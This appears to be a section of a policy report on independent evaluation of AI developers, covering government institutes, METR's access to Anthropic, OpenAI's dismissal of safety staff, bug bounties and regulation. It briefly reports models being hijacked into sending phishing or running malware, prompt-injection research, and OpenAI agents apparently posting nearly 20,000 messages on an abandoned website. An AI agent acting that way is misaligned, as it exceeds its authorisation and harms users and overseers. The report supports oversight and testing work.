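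Governments have their own interests, however. CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier than leading American ones to hijack and to trick into sending phishing emails or running malware. The finding is plausible, and Google DeepMind later also found a DeepSeek model very easy to attack. But the finding suits the American government, which wants American AI to win customers abroad, so a similar test by an institute in a third country would be more convincing.

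The institutes also draw on the same small group of specialists as the developers. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September, had worked at CAISI under two US administrations. His experience should be useful to OpenAI, but a tester who might later work for a developer has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

Skilled testers also make mistakes. AISI gave agents internet access in its cyber tests as standard practice but stopped after the incident in July, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

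### METR's access to Anthropic

METR mostly studies whether models might cause catastrophic harm, so its reviews don't show whether an email assistant would follow a stranger's instructions. But they are a good record of what happens when an evaluator depends on a developer for information.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support one of its conclusions, on the danger of models automating AI research. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response. The report also relied heavily on evidence that the public couldn't see, including internal tests and a staff survey. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says it had seen some of this evidence through other work and did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

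In October, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's next risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its own conclusions. In the published review, METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", so Anthropic evidently tolerated criticism in this case. But when a developer has a veto, the public sees only the reviews it allows and may never learn that it blocked another.

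Anthropic has since given up that veto. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

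The first big assessment after that announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much a developer can still withhold. It examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR describes Anthropic's right to withhold information as covering anything non-public, which is broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier, so the assessment may have started under different terms.

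METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

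Critics doubt that wider access makes METR independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

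Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms. Those terms answer the worry about blocked reports but leave Anthropic free to end the arrangement. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is evidence against the charge that Anthropic has captured it. Still, Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who have legal powers and whom a bank can't dismiss.

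METR's access has varied between developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR reported that they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI was more limited. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) to OpenAI's chief executive cites a New York Times report that OpenAI set the terms and supplied data on only one week of the agents' activity. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The investigators could have missed those posts however well they analysed their week of data.

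### Paying for evaluators

In its post on independent evaluators, Anthropic says that they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic had announced in September that it would also work with Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

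Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work, though Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which gives it more freedom than a small testing firm would have. But it also earns money by helping companies adopt AI, and a damaging report on a leading model could hurt that business.

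### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on a company's employees to explain its records and point out the ones that matter. In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company said in a public statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

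Korbak gives a different account. He says OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and replies that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.

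The three also published a joint letter denying that they leaked concerns about GPT-6 Astra to the press or did anything wrong in their contact with METR. They fear that OpenAI may use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

OpenAI hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The three cases may have different causes, since the reason Wang reports has no obvious connection with METR. But the dismissals could harm outside testing even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who has heard Korbak's account may hesitate before answering an evaluator's question, and the evaluator may never learn what the employee left out. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would protect the staff and make it easier for OpenAI to show that someone had broken the rules.

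### Academic researchers and bug hunters

University researchers can usually publish without anyone's approval, and much of the best evidence on prompt injection, including AgentDojo, comes from them. They can study open-weight models in full, but with closed products they generally see only what a customer sees, so they may not know which filters are running or whether the model changed during an experiment.

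Academic researchers are not fully independent either. Developers fund some university research, hire many of its authors and co-write many of the papers. Nasr and colleagues' study of 12 defences shows that such collaborations can produce harsh results. However, the defences it broke were mostly academic proposals and open tools, so the developers involved had less to lose than they would from a similar study of their newest agents.

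Bug bounties reward people who find flaws in a product. They suit agents fairly well, because a hunter can attack a real assistant with real tools and show exactly what happened. But the developer decides which flaws count, how much to pay and often when the hunter may publish. Google's bounty for AI products, for instance, covers attacks that make a product act against its user but not jailbreaks that only produce objectionable text, which is a sensible priority for agent security.

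A bug bounty can reveal weaknesses in an agent but can't prove that it is secure. Few reports may mean that the agent is strong or that the reward is too small to attract skilled people. Bounty hunters also rarely report how many of their attempts failed, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from their findings.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but they can do it themselves. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to bringing in qualified independent evaluators as well as running their own tests. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search properly and can't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can try to show in some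 other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but requires only disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider had tested the model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, relies on similar disclosures.

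The other commitments are promises. According to Anthropic's October post, companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines.

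| Rule | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding on developers of the most capable models | Adversarial testing, which the developer may do itself |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Independent outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on the largest developers | Disclosure of outsiders' part in testing |
| White House Accord | Promise | Work with independent auditors or evaluators |
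| Paris Call | Promise | Outside testing "where appropriate" |

None of these rules sets a specific test for prompt injection. The EU code and SB 53 deal with very severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A stolen supplier contract falls far below that threshold, but either set of rules would cover prompt injection that could lead to harm on that scale.

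The closest match is another part of the AI Act, which requires "high-risk" systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. This requirement could cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not an ordinary email assistant. Most providers of high-risk systems would check their own compliance. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these requirements.

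### Proposals for stronger independence

Some reformers want mandatory audits. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal promotes his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he says would require independent auditing. Such a law would work better if a public body accredited auditors after checking their skills and conflicts of interest. The same body could assign auditors to developers, so that auditors couldn't win more business by being lenient.

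Accreditation needs standards, and these are mostly missing. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science as well as the evaluators' independence. A scheme introduced too early might reward skill at paperwork more than skill at attacks, and so favour big consultancies over small teams. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Accreditation could usefully start with a narrow task such as testing indirect injection, where AgentDojo and the Arena already provide repeatable methods.

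Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, and someone else would choose the evaluators and set their fees. The best evidence for this idea is the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors, which included such a fund among its reforms. The fund's managers would have to be independent of the developers, or the conflict of interest would remain. The largest developers could probably afford to contribute, judging by the sums Anthropic and Accenture have announced. Smaller companies that build agents might not be able to, so a flat fee would hurt them most.

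Money also can't quickly create more experts. If every frontier model and important agent needed an outside audit, evaluators would run short of people who can both attack an agent and understand its software. Fredrikson already sees a shortage of skilled attackers for Gray Swan's contests. Automated attackers could do some of the routine work, but the best ones belong to developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

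Outside researchers need protection more than access to company offices. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to commit not to sue people or close their accounts for testing models in good faith, provided they follow the rules for disclosing flaws. The obvious objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Universities or other outside bodies could vet applicants, though this would slow down bug hunters who have no institution behind them.

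Employees need protection as well. SB 53 shields some safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Extending it to cover reports to approved evaluators would help employees in Korbak's position, whatever the truth of his own case. The law would still have to let companies punish staff who leaked customers' data or working attacks.

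The last proposal is a right to publish. Developers fairly object that a full report might give criminals a working injection or reveal valuable research to competitors. Anthropic's new terms with METR are a reasonable compromise for most material, but the public still cannot judge a disputed redaction. A government institute could inspect the removed passages and state whether they supported the evaluator's conclusion. AISI and CAISI already hold the full set of attacks from Gray Swan's competition, so there is some precedent for trusting them with material that would be dangerous to publish.
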